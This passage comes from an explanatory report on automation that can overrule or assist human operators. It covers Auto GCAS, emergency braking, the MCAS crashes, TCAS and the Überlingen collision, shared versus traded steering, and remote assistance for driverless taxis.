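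Auto GCAS can fail in a similar way. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the fault disabled Auto GCAS and left the pilot, who was flying in cloud, with attitude instruments that gave conflicting readings. He ejected at 710 feet and survived. A single fault affected both the pilot and the safety system because they depended on the same equipment.

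Taiwan lost an F-16V without Auto GCAS in January 2026, after its pilot had reported a fault in the mission computer (FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*). The loss renewed calls to install the system sooner. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews for *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS would not have worked, because it takes its data from the same mission computer.

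Pilots can also leave the system off. Researchers who surveyed F-16 pilots found that some units flew without it and others turned it off in formation, according to slides published by the National Academies. The worry about using it in formation is reasonable, because a sudden pull-up could hit a neighbouring aircraft. Pilots came to trust the system more as they heard about the saves, especially after seeing the video of the Arizona student, but a new kind of nuisance activation was also causing concern.

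The right moment to intervene depends on how people normally fly the aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested NASA software that can overrule the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. The software prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when run on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where pilots approach the ground on purpose.

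### Automatic emergency braking

A car's emergency brake is harder to time, because a driver can often avoid a collision by steering after it is too late to stop. Suppose the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², as in the earlier lorry example, and the driver must move 2 m sideways to miss an obstacle, accelerating sideways at 5 m/s². The swerve takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.9 seconds, at any speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

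| Speed | Last point at which braking can stop the car | Last point at which swerving can miss the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 6 m away | 9 m away |
| 72 km/h | 25 m away | 18 m away |
| 108 km/h | 56 m away | 27 m away |

At 36 km/h, the computer can wait until the driver can no longer swerve and still stop in time. At 108 km/h, it has to brake 56 m from the obstacle to prevent a crash, but a driver who means to change lanes still has about a second to do so at that point. If it waits until the driver can no longer swerve, at 27 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 78 km/h. Carmakers therefore have to accept either more needless braking at high speed or more crashes that braking makes less severe but doesn't prevent.

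Crash records show that automatic emergency braking has a large overall benefit. A January 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers and the US government, compared cars with and without the system. It found that the system cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. An earlier IIHS study found a reduction of 27% for systems that only warn the driver and 50% for those that also brake, which suggests that automatic braking prevents many crashes that a warning alone would not.

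The results for pedestrians are weaker. The partnership found 9% fewer frontal crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. IIHS found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but no difference on unlit roads at night. Performance also drops at higher speeds. In track tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2024, new cars avoided every collision with a stationary car at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), but none at 55 mph.

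False activations are hard to avoid because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a driver has one real emergency in 20 years, and the computer also brakes needlessly once a year. Only 1 activation in 21, or just under 5%, is justified. If hitting another car is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the system is worth having as long as more than 1 activation in 101, or about 1%, is justified. The driver may still disagree after experiencing 20 needless stops and perhaps no rescue.

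NHTSA has investigated nearly 3 million Hondas over complaints of unexpected braking, including reports of dozens of crashes. Nobody knows the true rate, because most drivers who experience unexpected braking never report it.

In April 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring new cars, originally starting in September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The rule also includes tests for false activation, such as driving over a steel plate and driving between two parked cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It had earlier objected that cars would have to brake well before their drivers, or the drivers behind, would expect. The table supports the objection about timing, but it does not show how many extra crashes such braking would cause.

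### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, a computer that could overrule the pilots caused two crashes. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. To make it feel like the older models, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wing met the air at too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

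The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 after another sensor failed, and 157 people died.

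The decision rule shows why a single sensor was not enough for MCAS. Suppose that a dangerously steep angle occurs on 1 flight in 10 million, and that a sensor falsely indicates one on 1 flight in a million. Then 10 of every 11 high readings are false, so p is about 9%. Acting needlessly can crash the aircraft, so C is as large as L, the threshold is 50%, and MCAS should not have acted. If MCAS had required high readings from two independent sensors, both would be falsely high on only 1 flight in a trillion, and the angle would nearly always be dangerously steep when both readings were high.

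Real sensors aren't fully independent, though. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions during a climb over Spain. The computers rejected the correct sensor and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew recovered by switching off some of the computers that processed the readings. Comparing sensors reduces false interventions, but pilots also need a way to stop the ones that still happen.

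The 737 MAX had cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor moving the tail. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews had to recognise its effects without knowing it existed. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup handwheel. They then switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

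| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Predicted path meets the mapped terrain | One sensor reads too high |
| When it acts | After the point at which pilots would normally pull up | As soon as the reading passes a limit |
| How long it acts | One roll and pull-up, then control returns to the pilot | Up to about ten seconds, again and again |
| How the pilot stops it | Overrides it at any time | Pauses it with the trim switches or disconnects the motor |
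| What the pilot knows | Display shows a recovery approaching | Nothing in the manual |
| Cost of a false activation | A few seconds of hard climbing, usually harmless away from other aircraft | Possible loss of the aircraft |

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, and limits its strength so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. These changes bring MCAS closer to Auto GCAS in three rows of the table: the evidence it uses, how long it acts and how easily the pilot can stop it.

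### When the computer commands and the pilot flies

In the airliner collision avoidance system TCAS, the computer chooses the manoeuvre and the pilot flies it, and neither is supposed to wait for the air traffic controller.

TCAS estimates how soon two aircraft will meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed:

τ = distance / closing speed

If two airliners are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, τ (distance divided by closing speed) is 6/720 of an hour, or 30 seconds. A fixed distance would be a poor trigger, because aircraft the same distance apart but closing at 120 knots have three minutes.

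The formula can warn too late when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a τ of three minutes, yet a small turn could bring them together within seconds. TCAS therefore also reacts when the distance falls below a minimum, and it checks whether the aircraft will be close in height. If so, it first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb".

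When one aircraft's TCAS selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a data-link instruction not to pass above the first, and the other aircraft's TCAS selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the TCAS on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its selection.

TCAS assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, then accelerates gently to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 30 seconds' warning, an aircraft in level flight climbs or descends about 590 feet, so two aircraft moving in opposite directions open a gap of nearly 1,200 feet. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to respond moves only about 340 feet. If both pilots descend at the same rate, the gap doesn't grow.

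### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller responsible for both, in Zurich, was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and the visual conflict alert on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

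Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published the following sequence in 2004.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews received a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descended |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
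| 13 | The Boeing's crew told the controller that they were descending on a TCAS advisory |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the crew kept following the controller. They had some reason to, since he had spoken first, sounded urgent and was responsible for keeping aircraft apart. But he did not know what TCAS had advised, because TCAS does not report to controllers automatically. His instruction sent the Tupolev the same way as the Boeing.

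The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against their TCAS advisory. It also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, while other documents told pilots to follow TCAS.

In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. Japanese investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, to make clear which instruction takes priority, but it had not done so by the time of the Überlingen collision.

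ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved TCAS so that it can reverse its advisories sooner if one aircraft moves the wrong way.

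The rule makes sense because the two computers exchange their choices within a second, while a controller sees a radar picture several seconds old. Its effect depends on whether pilots follow it. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm used radar data from around Boston to study how pilots responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS is designed for. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

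Some of the pilots who did the opposite had probably seen the other aircraft and judged there was no danger, as often happens around a busy airport. The figures cover one area some years ago, so they are weak evidence of how airline crews respond today at 36,000 feet. But a pilot who ignores an advisory also weakens the other aircraft's protection, because the direction its TCAS has selected depends on both pilots complying.

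### Advisories by optimisation

Experts wrote the rules in TCAS by hand and adjusted them over many years. Its successor, ACAS X, derives its advisories from a model of how aircraft move and a list of costs. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos describe how this works. The designers assign a very high cost to a near collision, and much smaller costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then calculates the expected cost of each possible action in each situation:

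cost of an action now = immediate cost + average cost of the best choices afterwards

The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards a second at a time, so the penalty for what comes next has always been calculated already. It stores the results in a large table before any aircraft flies. In the air, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, looks up the penalties and selects the action with the lowest penalty. The original decision rule compares acting now with never acting, while this calculation also includes the option of waiting.

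For example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1, and there is a 2% chance that two aircraft are on a collision course. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, so under the simple rule, the computer should issue an advisory now. But suppose that in ten seconds the computer will be able to determine whether the danger is real, and that an advisory would still work 98% of the time. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.02 × (1 + 0.02 × 1,000), or 0.42, which is less than the penalty of 1 for an advisory now. If an advisory would work only half the time after the delay, the expected penalty for waiting is about 10, and the computer should act at once.

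In the designers' simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision while issuing fewer advisories than TCAS. The result depends on the penalties people chose and on how well the model matches reality. One improvement is that the model treats the pilot's response as uncertain, instead of assuming every pilot reacts after exactly 5 seconds. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published standards for the airliner version in 2018.

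To avoid slow responses by pilots, Airbus lets the autopilot fly the advisory on some aircraft, a function regulators first approved on the A380 in 2009. The pilots watch, and can disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. If the autopilot starts at once instead of after 5 seconds, the aircraft moves a further 125 feet at the standard rate. The autopilot also avoids going the wrong way or pulling so hard that it injures people in the cabin.

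The US Air Force has developed a fully automatic system for fighters that avoids midair collisions by choosing from nine manoeuvres and coordinating them with the other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the software was ready but the Air Force lacked a suitable encrypted data link between aircraft. Auto GCAS needs no such link because it only has to avoid the ground.

TCAS does not issue instructions when following them could be more dangerous than the other aircraft. It gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, partly because an aircraft that descended in response might hit the ground. On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory 19 seconds earlier, but they were too low for TCAS to issue a resolution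 advisory.

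## Is it better to share the steering or to hand it back and forth?

In haptic shared control, the computer helps to steer for the whole trip through a motor on the driver's steering wheel, whereas an emergency brake acts by itself and only at the last moment. Supporters expect drivers to stay attentive because they never stop steering. Critics reply that drivers also keep making mistakes this way, and that a computer can often steer better alone.

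### Two hands on one wheel

The computer calculates the angle at which the steering wheel should be, and the motor pulls the wheel towards that angle like a spring. In the simplest version, the motor's torque (turning force) is:

τ = K × (θ_computer − θ_wheel)

Here θ_computer is the computer's target angle and θ_wheel is the wheel's actual angle. K is the stiffness, which sets how hard the motor pulls for each degree of difference.

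Suppose a box is lying in the lane. The driver steers 10° left to avoid it, while the computer's target is 10° right. If K is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the driver has to apply 0.2 × 20 = 4 newton metres to hold the wheel at 10° left, which on a wheel 38 cm across is like holding up a 2 kg bag at the rim. The car goes left, and the driver can feel the computer pulling right. If K were five times as high, the bag would weigh over 10 kg and the driver might not be able to hold the wheel there. If K were a tenth of its original value, the driver might not notice the disagreement.

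A driver can also change the balance without pressing a button. Gripping the wheel and tensing the arms makes the wheel harder for the motor to turn, and relaxing lets the motor do more of the steering.

Blending, or input mixing, gives up the direct link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, which receive a weighted sum of the two commands:

u = a × u_human + (1 − a) × u_computer

The weight a lies between 0 (the computer decides) and 1 (the driver decides). Counting left as negative, the driver's command is −10° and the computer's is +10°. If a is 0.5, the combined command is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0. The car drives straight into the box, although either the driver or the computer alone would have missed it. To go 10° left, the driver would have to turn the wheel 30° left, and in the basic version they can't tell this from the feel of the wheel.

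Haptic sharing can produce the same bad compromise. If the driver applies only 2 newton metres of torque, that torque balances the motor's when the wheel is straight. But the driver can feel that the wheel has not reached the intended angle and push harder.

Traded control resolves the conflict by switching the steering between driver and computer. In the version George and colleagues tested, the computer stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver had stayed below that level for a second.

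### The Michigan experiment

In *Who's the Boss?* (2020), Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how well a driver and a computer cover for each other's mistakes. Ten men and one woman, aged 23 to 40, used a simple simulator with a motorised steering wheel. The vehicle travelled at a constant 10 m/s along a winding 850-metre track. Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline. Each obstacle appeared 40 m ahead, which left about 4 seconds to avoid it.

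The researchers compared five conditions:

- **Manual Control:** The driver steered alone.
- **Automatic Control:** The computer steered alone.
- **Autopilot:** The computer steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over. Pressing it again handed control back.
- **Active Safety:** The driver steered until the computer predicted a collision. The motor then turned the wheel to avoid the obstacle and switched off.
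- **Haptic Shared Control:** Both steered throughout, and the driver could overpower the motor.

Each participant drove three runs in each condition except Automatic Control. In every run, the researchers left two obstacles off the driver's screen ("human faults") and withheld the positions of two others from the computer ("automation faults"). Both the driver and the computer could detect the remaining six. The drivers knew there would be faults, but not where.

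| Condition | Hits when both could detect the obstacle | Hits when only the computer could | Hits when only the driver could | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

When the drivers or the computer steered alone, they avoided every obstacle they could detect and hit the 20% they couldn't. All three ways of combining them did much better.

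Active Safety did worst because of the obstacles that drivers couldn't see. The wheel began to turn for no visible reason, and drivers often refused to let it. The wheel's motor was over a third stiffer than in the other two conditions, but drivers still sometimes overpowered it. With Autopilot, drivers mostly left the wheel alone, so the computer avoided most of the obstacles that were hidden from them. But they were slower to respond when the computer missed an obstacle. On average, the vehicle was only 8.3 m from the obstacle when it moved clear of the centreline, compared with 9.7 m for Haptic Shared Control and 11 m for Active Safety.

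Drivers using Haptic Shared Control hit the fewest obstacles, but the difference from Autopilot could be due to chance. The only clear difference in hits between the three conditions was that drivers using Active Safety hit more of the hidden obstacles. The better evidence for haptic sharing is that drivers took a tighter path round the obstacles they avoided, and started to turn earlier than with Autopilot.

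### Collisions when nothing was wrong

In the three combined conditions, there were also nine hits on obstacles that both the driver and the computer could detect. When steering alone, the drivers had avoided all 264 obstacles they could see, and the computer had avoided all 24 it could detect. If combining them had made no difference, and every obstacle counted as a separate trial, the probability of all nine hits falling in the combined conditions would be about 3%. So combining the driver and the computer probably caused some collisions. Only one of the nine hits occurred with haptic sharing, and it could easily have been bad luck.

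These collisions matter more on a real road, where faults are much rarer. A driver alone might hit only 1 obstacle in 1,000. Sharing could prevent all of those collisions, but it would have no net benefit if it also caused collisions with 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles the driver would have avoided. An experiment with 198 such obstacles is far too small to rule out that rate.

The frequent faults probably also kept the drivers alert, and Bhardwaj and colleagues expect people to handle a rare fault very differently. The tests were run at a low, constant speed. The result therefore shows that sharing can work when drivers expect faults, but drivers on a dull commute don't expect them.

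The motorcyclist experiment by George and colleagues has some of the same limits, since its drivers also met a failure in every automated trial. With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner than with traded control, had a longer time to collision and never had to push as hard, but the average conflict between their forces and the motor's was no lower. The researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes, so time to collision is the fairer comparison, and shared steering had only a modest advantage on that measure. Warnings or takeover requests, which the traded mode lacked, might have narrowed the gap.

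### The case for sharing

David Abbink and Joost de Winter, both at Delft University of Technology, debated the two designs in front of students for about ten years. In 2022 they published the debate with Bastiaan Petermeijer, who took a middle position.

Abbink blames the problems of supervising automation on trading control between driver and computer, not on the automation. The same software can steer while the driver watches, or it can guide the driver's hands. A driver who is always steering can feel what the computer is about to do, learn where it tends to go wrong and correct it without switching it off. Arm reflexes also respond quickly to a force on the wheel.

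In a 2008 simulator experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed just before a bend without alerting the drivers. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had let the automation steer went off the road.

Airline pilots have traded control with autopilots for decades, but Abbink doesn't think drivers can copy them. Pilots are selected and trained at length, work in pairs and usually have much more time to respond. He would prefer traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on. Until then, he thinks a driver who is responsible for the car should be steering it.

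### The case for trading

De Winter replies that the gains from sharing are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 cm with haptic guidance. On a wider road, another study found 23 cm by hand and 14 to 16 cm with guidance. Computers also already do better alone at keeping a car in the centre of its lane, so he sees no reason to involve a driver's hands.

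The gain can be larger in an emergency. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. Drivers still hit 15.2% of the obstacles with haptic sharing, but that was over a quarter fewer than the 21.2% they hit under manual control.

Sharing also has some of the problems that Abbink attributes to trading. In a simulator, people averaged 113 km/h with haptic steering and 106 km/h without it, and the higher speed lengthens the braking distance by about 15%. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the guidance above a set speed. Drivers can also lose track of whether the system is on. When the wheel is at the computer's target angle, the torque in the equation is zero, so the system feels as if it is off.

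Shared steering can also cause conflicts. If the computer starts a lane change that the driver doesn't want, the two push against each other, and no software can predict a driver's intentions perfectly. In a survey of drivers' trust in systems already on sale, lane-keeping assistance scored lower than adaptive cruise control, partly because people found it uncomfortable, and drivers who switch it off get no benefit from it.

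Abbink hopes that drivers will keep their skills if they steer constantly. De Winter points out that physically guiding someone's movements can hamper learning, but no long-term comparison of the two designs exists to settle this.

In another simulator study, the automation steered round a pedestrian, but in some trials the researchers made it fail, either by doing nothing or by steering into oncoming traffic. To support his case, De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the computer steered correctly in 990 and into traffic in the other 10.

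| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Computer alone, with the steering wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Driver and computer, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and computer, with weak guidance | 228 |

Shared steering did worse because it still needed the driver to respond correctly. According to De Winter, the computer alone would have fewer collisions even if it steered the wrong way in a quarter of emergencies.

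However, the calculation covers only real emergencies. A computer that can disconnect the steering wheel might also swerve when there is no danger, and false alarms can easily outnumber real emergencies, as they can with emergency braking. When the automation steered into traffic, drivers with a connected wheel prevented more of the collisions than drivers with a disconnected one.

The calculation also has little bearing on an ordinary motorway drive, where the driver supervises for hours and has to catch the computer's mistakes. Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act only for a moment and nobody relies on them for routine driving. De Winter accused him of excluding the best counterexample. A car could in principle share the steering most of the time and swerve automatically in an emergency, but designers would need to make sure that the suddenly turning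 wheel doesn't injure the driver.

De Winter also considers the 2008 experiment unrealistic, because the automation would have to fail completely, without warning, at the worst possible moment. That is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate risk, but a weaker objection to the design, because a supervised car needs a driver precisely for rare failures.

### How complex are the surroundings?

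Petermeijer thought both of them had picked evidence that suited their views. He had helped run a test-track study in which the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control could correct the path and keep the help, but felt the wheel pushing back. Both approaches could be annoying, though drivers preferred shared control. He also found little evidence for Abbink's central claim that steering keeps people mentally engaged. After months of use, a driver might have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else.

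He suggested that the better design depends on how complex the surroundings are, and de Winter and colleagues present this as their common ground.

| Surroundings | Design expected to work best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a clear motorway | Traded control | The automation rarely fails and can give plenty of notice |
| Moderately complex | Shared control | The automation may fail suddenly, and the driver is already steering |
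| Very complex, such as a crowded city centre | Manual control | The automation would need correcting too often |

The boundaries are hypothesized and have not been measured. Petermeijer expected traded control to spread into more complex surroundings as the technology improved. His 2022 example of what it could do was a Mercedes-Benz system that drove on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver 10 seconds' notice to take over.

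Driverless taxis now carry passengers through the kind of city traffic that he had assigned to manual control, so the boundary has moved for those vehicles. But they also avoid the problem under debate, because no passenger has to take over. The company is responsible for the driving, and the car can stop itself. Abbink said he would give up sharing at roughly this point.

George and colleagues note that early driverless services have reduced some types of crash, but that most automated systems on sale are still at Level 2. On the same street, a driverless taxi may manage alone while a Level 2 car needs constant correction. The choice between sharing the steering and handing it back and forth therefore depends not only on how complex the street is, but also on what the car can do and who must step in when it fails.

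A proper test of the hypothesis would use the same automation in both modes, on roads ranging from simple to very complex. The Michigan experiment used one track and George and colleagues used one rural road, so neither can show how complex a road must be before the better mode becomes the worse one.

### Help that adapts to the driver

A fixed stiffness is a compromise, because a stiffer motor helps more when the driver makes a mistake but is harder to overpower when the computer makes one. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that their motor was too stiff when the computer was wrong, and suggested varying the stiffness with how actively the driver is steering.

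Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, apply a similar idea to speed. Their car has to merge between two others, and the computer helps the driver to adjust the gaps. The car's acceleration is a plain sum of the two commands:

u = u_human + u_computer

The computer's response depends on an estimate of whether the driver is finding the task easy or hard. Wu and colleagues treat the task as hard when this number reaches 1:

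difficulty = (speed × desired time gap) / (0.7 × distance to the car in front)

The model uses a desired time gap of 1.09 seconds, based on recorded traffic on a Californian motorway. At 10 m/s, a 20 m gap gives a difficulty of 0.78, which counts as easy, and a 12 m gap gives 1.30, which counts as hard. In a hard situation, the modelled driver reacts more to the speed of the car in front and less to their own preferred speed. The computer has a different set of responses for each state, and the design allows for some wrong estimates.

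The goal is to merge without forcing the car behind to brake harder than the car in front did. In 100 simulated runs, the front car braked for two seconds, then sped up again. Without help, the speed of the car behind varied 1.59 times as much as the front car's. With help, the ratio fell to 0.86. In a typical run, the merge took 4.6 seconds with help and 7.5 seconds without it.

However, the computer was doing about three quarters of the work and sometimes pushed hard against the driver, so Wu and colleagues designed a gentler version that limits its own contribution. It completed the same merge in 6 seconds, with smoother acceleration. They also compared it with two merges that Level 2 cars had made in real traffic. The gentler version was faster in both (5.9 seconds instead of 7.2, and 6.3 instead of 9.3), but disturbed the car behind more.

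The "driver" in all of these tests was a set of equations fitted to traffic recordings, so the results can't show how people would respond to the help. A real driver might brake if the car accelerated unexpectedly, or leave more and more of the work to the computer. The difficulty formula also uses only speed and distance, so it gives the same result for an alert driver and one who is reading a phone.

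Adding the commands also has the same problem that blending had with the box in the road. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² to merge ahead of another car and the computer brakes at 1 m/s² to merge behind it, the driver's car keeps its speed and stays beside the other car.

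## Can remote staff supply judgement to many vehicles at once?

Shared steering and traded steering both need an attentive driver in every car. A driverless taxi has none, but its operator can have remote staff help one car after another. A few dozen people could then supply judgement to thousands of vehicles. This works only if the cars rarely need help at the same time and a person can make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds.

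### One request from start to finish

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use remote staff. Their replies describe much the same procedure for remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the advice that Aurora's driverless lorries receive to what a dispatcher tells a human driver.

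Suppose a driverless taxi is about to collect a passenger outside a hotel, where there are traffic cones across part of the lane. Its software can't tell whether the cones close the lane or only protect a delivery. The car stops and sends a request for help, with its camera pictures and either a question or a proposed path.

Waymo calls its remote assistants "agents". Its software sends the request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle. At Zoox, the agent's screen also shows what the car has detected and what it plans to do. The agent studies the scene, then answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another. In a case like the one at the hotel, a Motional agent might suggest two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage.

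The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and may follow it, delay it or reject it. Waymo's reply to Markey gives the example of a car that waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The agent then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

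If nobody answers, an Aurora lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the motorway. If Motional's agents can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to fetch it.

Remote agents don't have to watch one vehicle for hours in case it makes a mistake, which is the part of supervision people do worst. But they have the other problem Bainbridge described, which is taking over a situation without knowing what led up to it. An agent has only a few seconds to work out what is happening, and can see only what the car's cameras show.

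### Remote driving and the effect of delay

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a data link. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff may do this. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to get there.

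Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used this tool outside training.

The low speeds limit the harm a delay can do. In 300 milliseconds (ms), a car travels 27 cm at 2 mph, 1.3 m at 10 mph and 9 m at 30 m/s. The delay also occurs twice, because the picture has to reach the remote driver and their command has to travel back. With a delay of 250 ms each way, a car at 30 m/s would travel 15 m, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

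The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collected the companies' figures for one-way delay, some of them from follow-up questions.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff and 250 ms for overseas staff (medians) |
| May Mobility | Usually 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms from agent to car |
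| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance, but argues that any delay matters when a car in danger needs guidance. Waymo replies that it doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions, because the car does all the braking and swerving itself.

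When a remote agent gives a car advice, the agent's thinking time matters more than the delay on the link. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 1.25 m in 250 ms, but 25 m while an agent spends 5 seconds studying the picture. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save 100 ms each way and leave the 5 seconds unchanged. Wherever the agent is, the car has to check again that the path is clear before it moves.

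A lost connection is more serious than a slow one. Most of the companies say their vehicles will find a safe place to stop if they lose the connection, but Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicles can get there without human advice.

### How many agents does a fleet need?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. About half the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 included a US-based team that handles the most complex events, such as collisions.

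None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives, because a car may ask for confirmation even when it could proceed confidently. Markey's office considers the figure essential for judging how autonomous the cars are.

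Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on how often agents can help. Its cars drive just over 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents working round the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, roughly 10.6 seconds per mile. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can give at most one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives, even if they are never idle. They therefore can't be driving the whole fleet by remote control, but they could still be helping on most trips.

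The number of agents busy at any moment depends on how often cars ask and how long each request takes:

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

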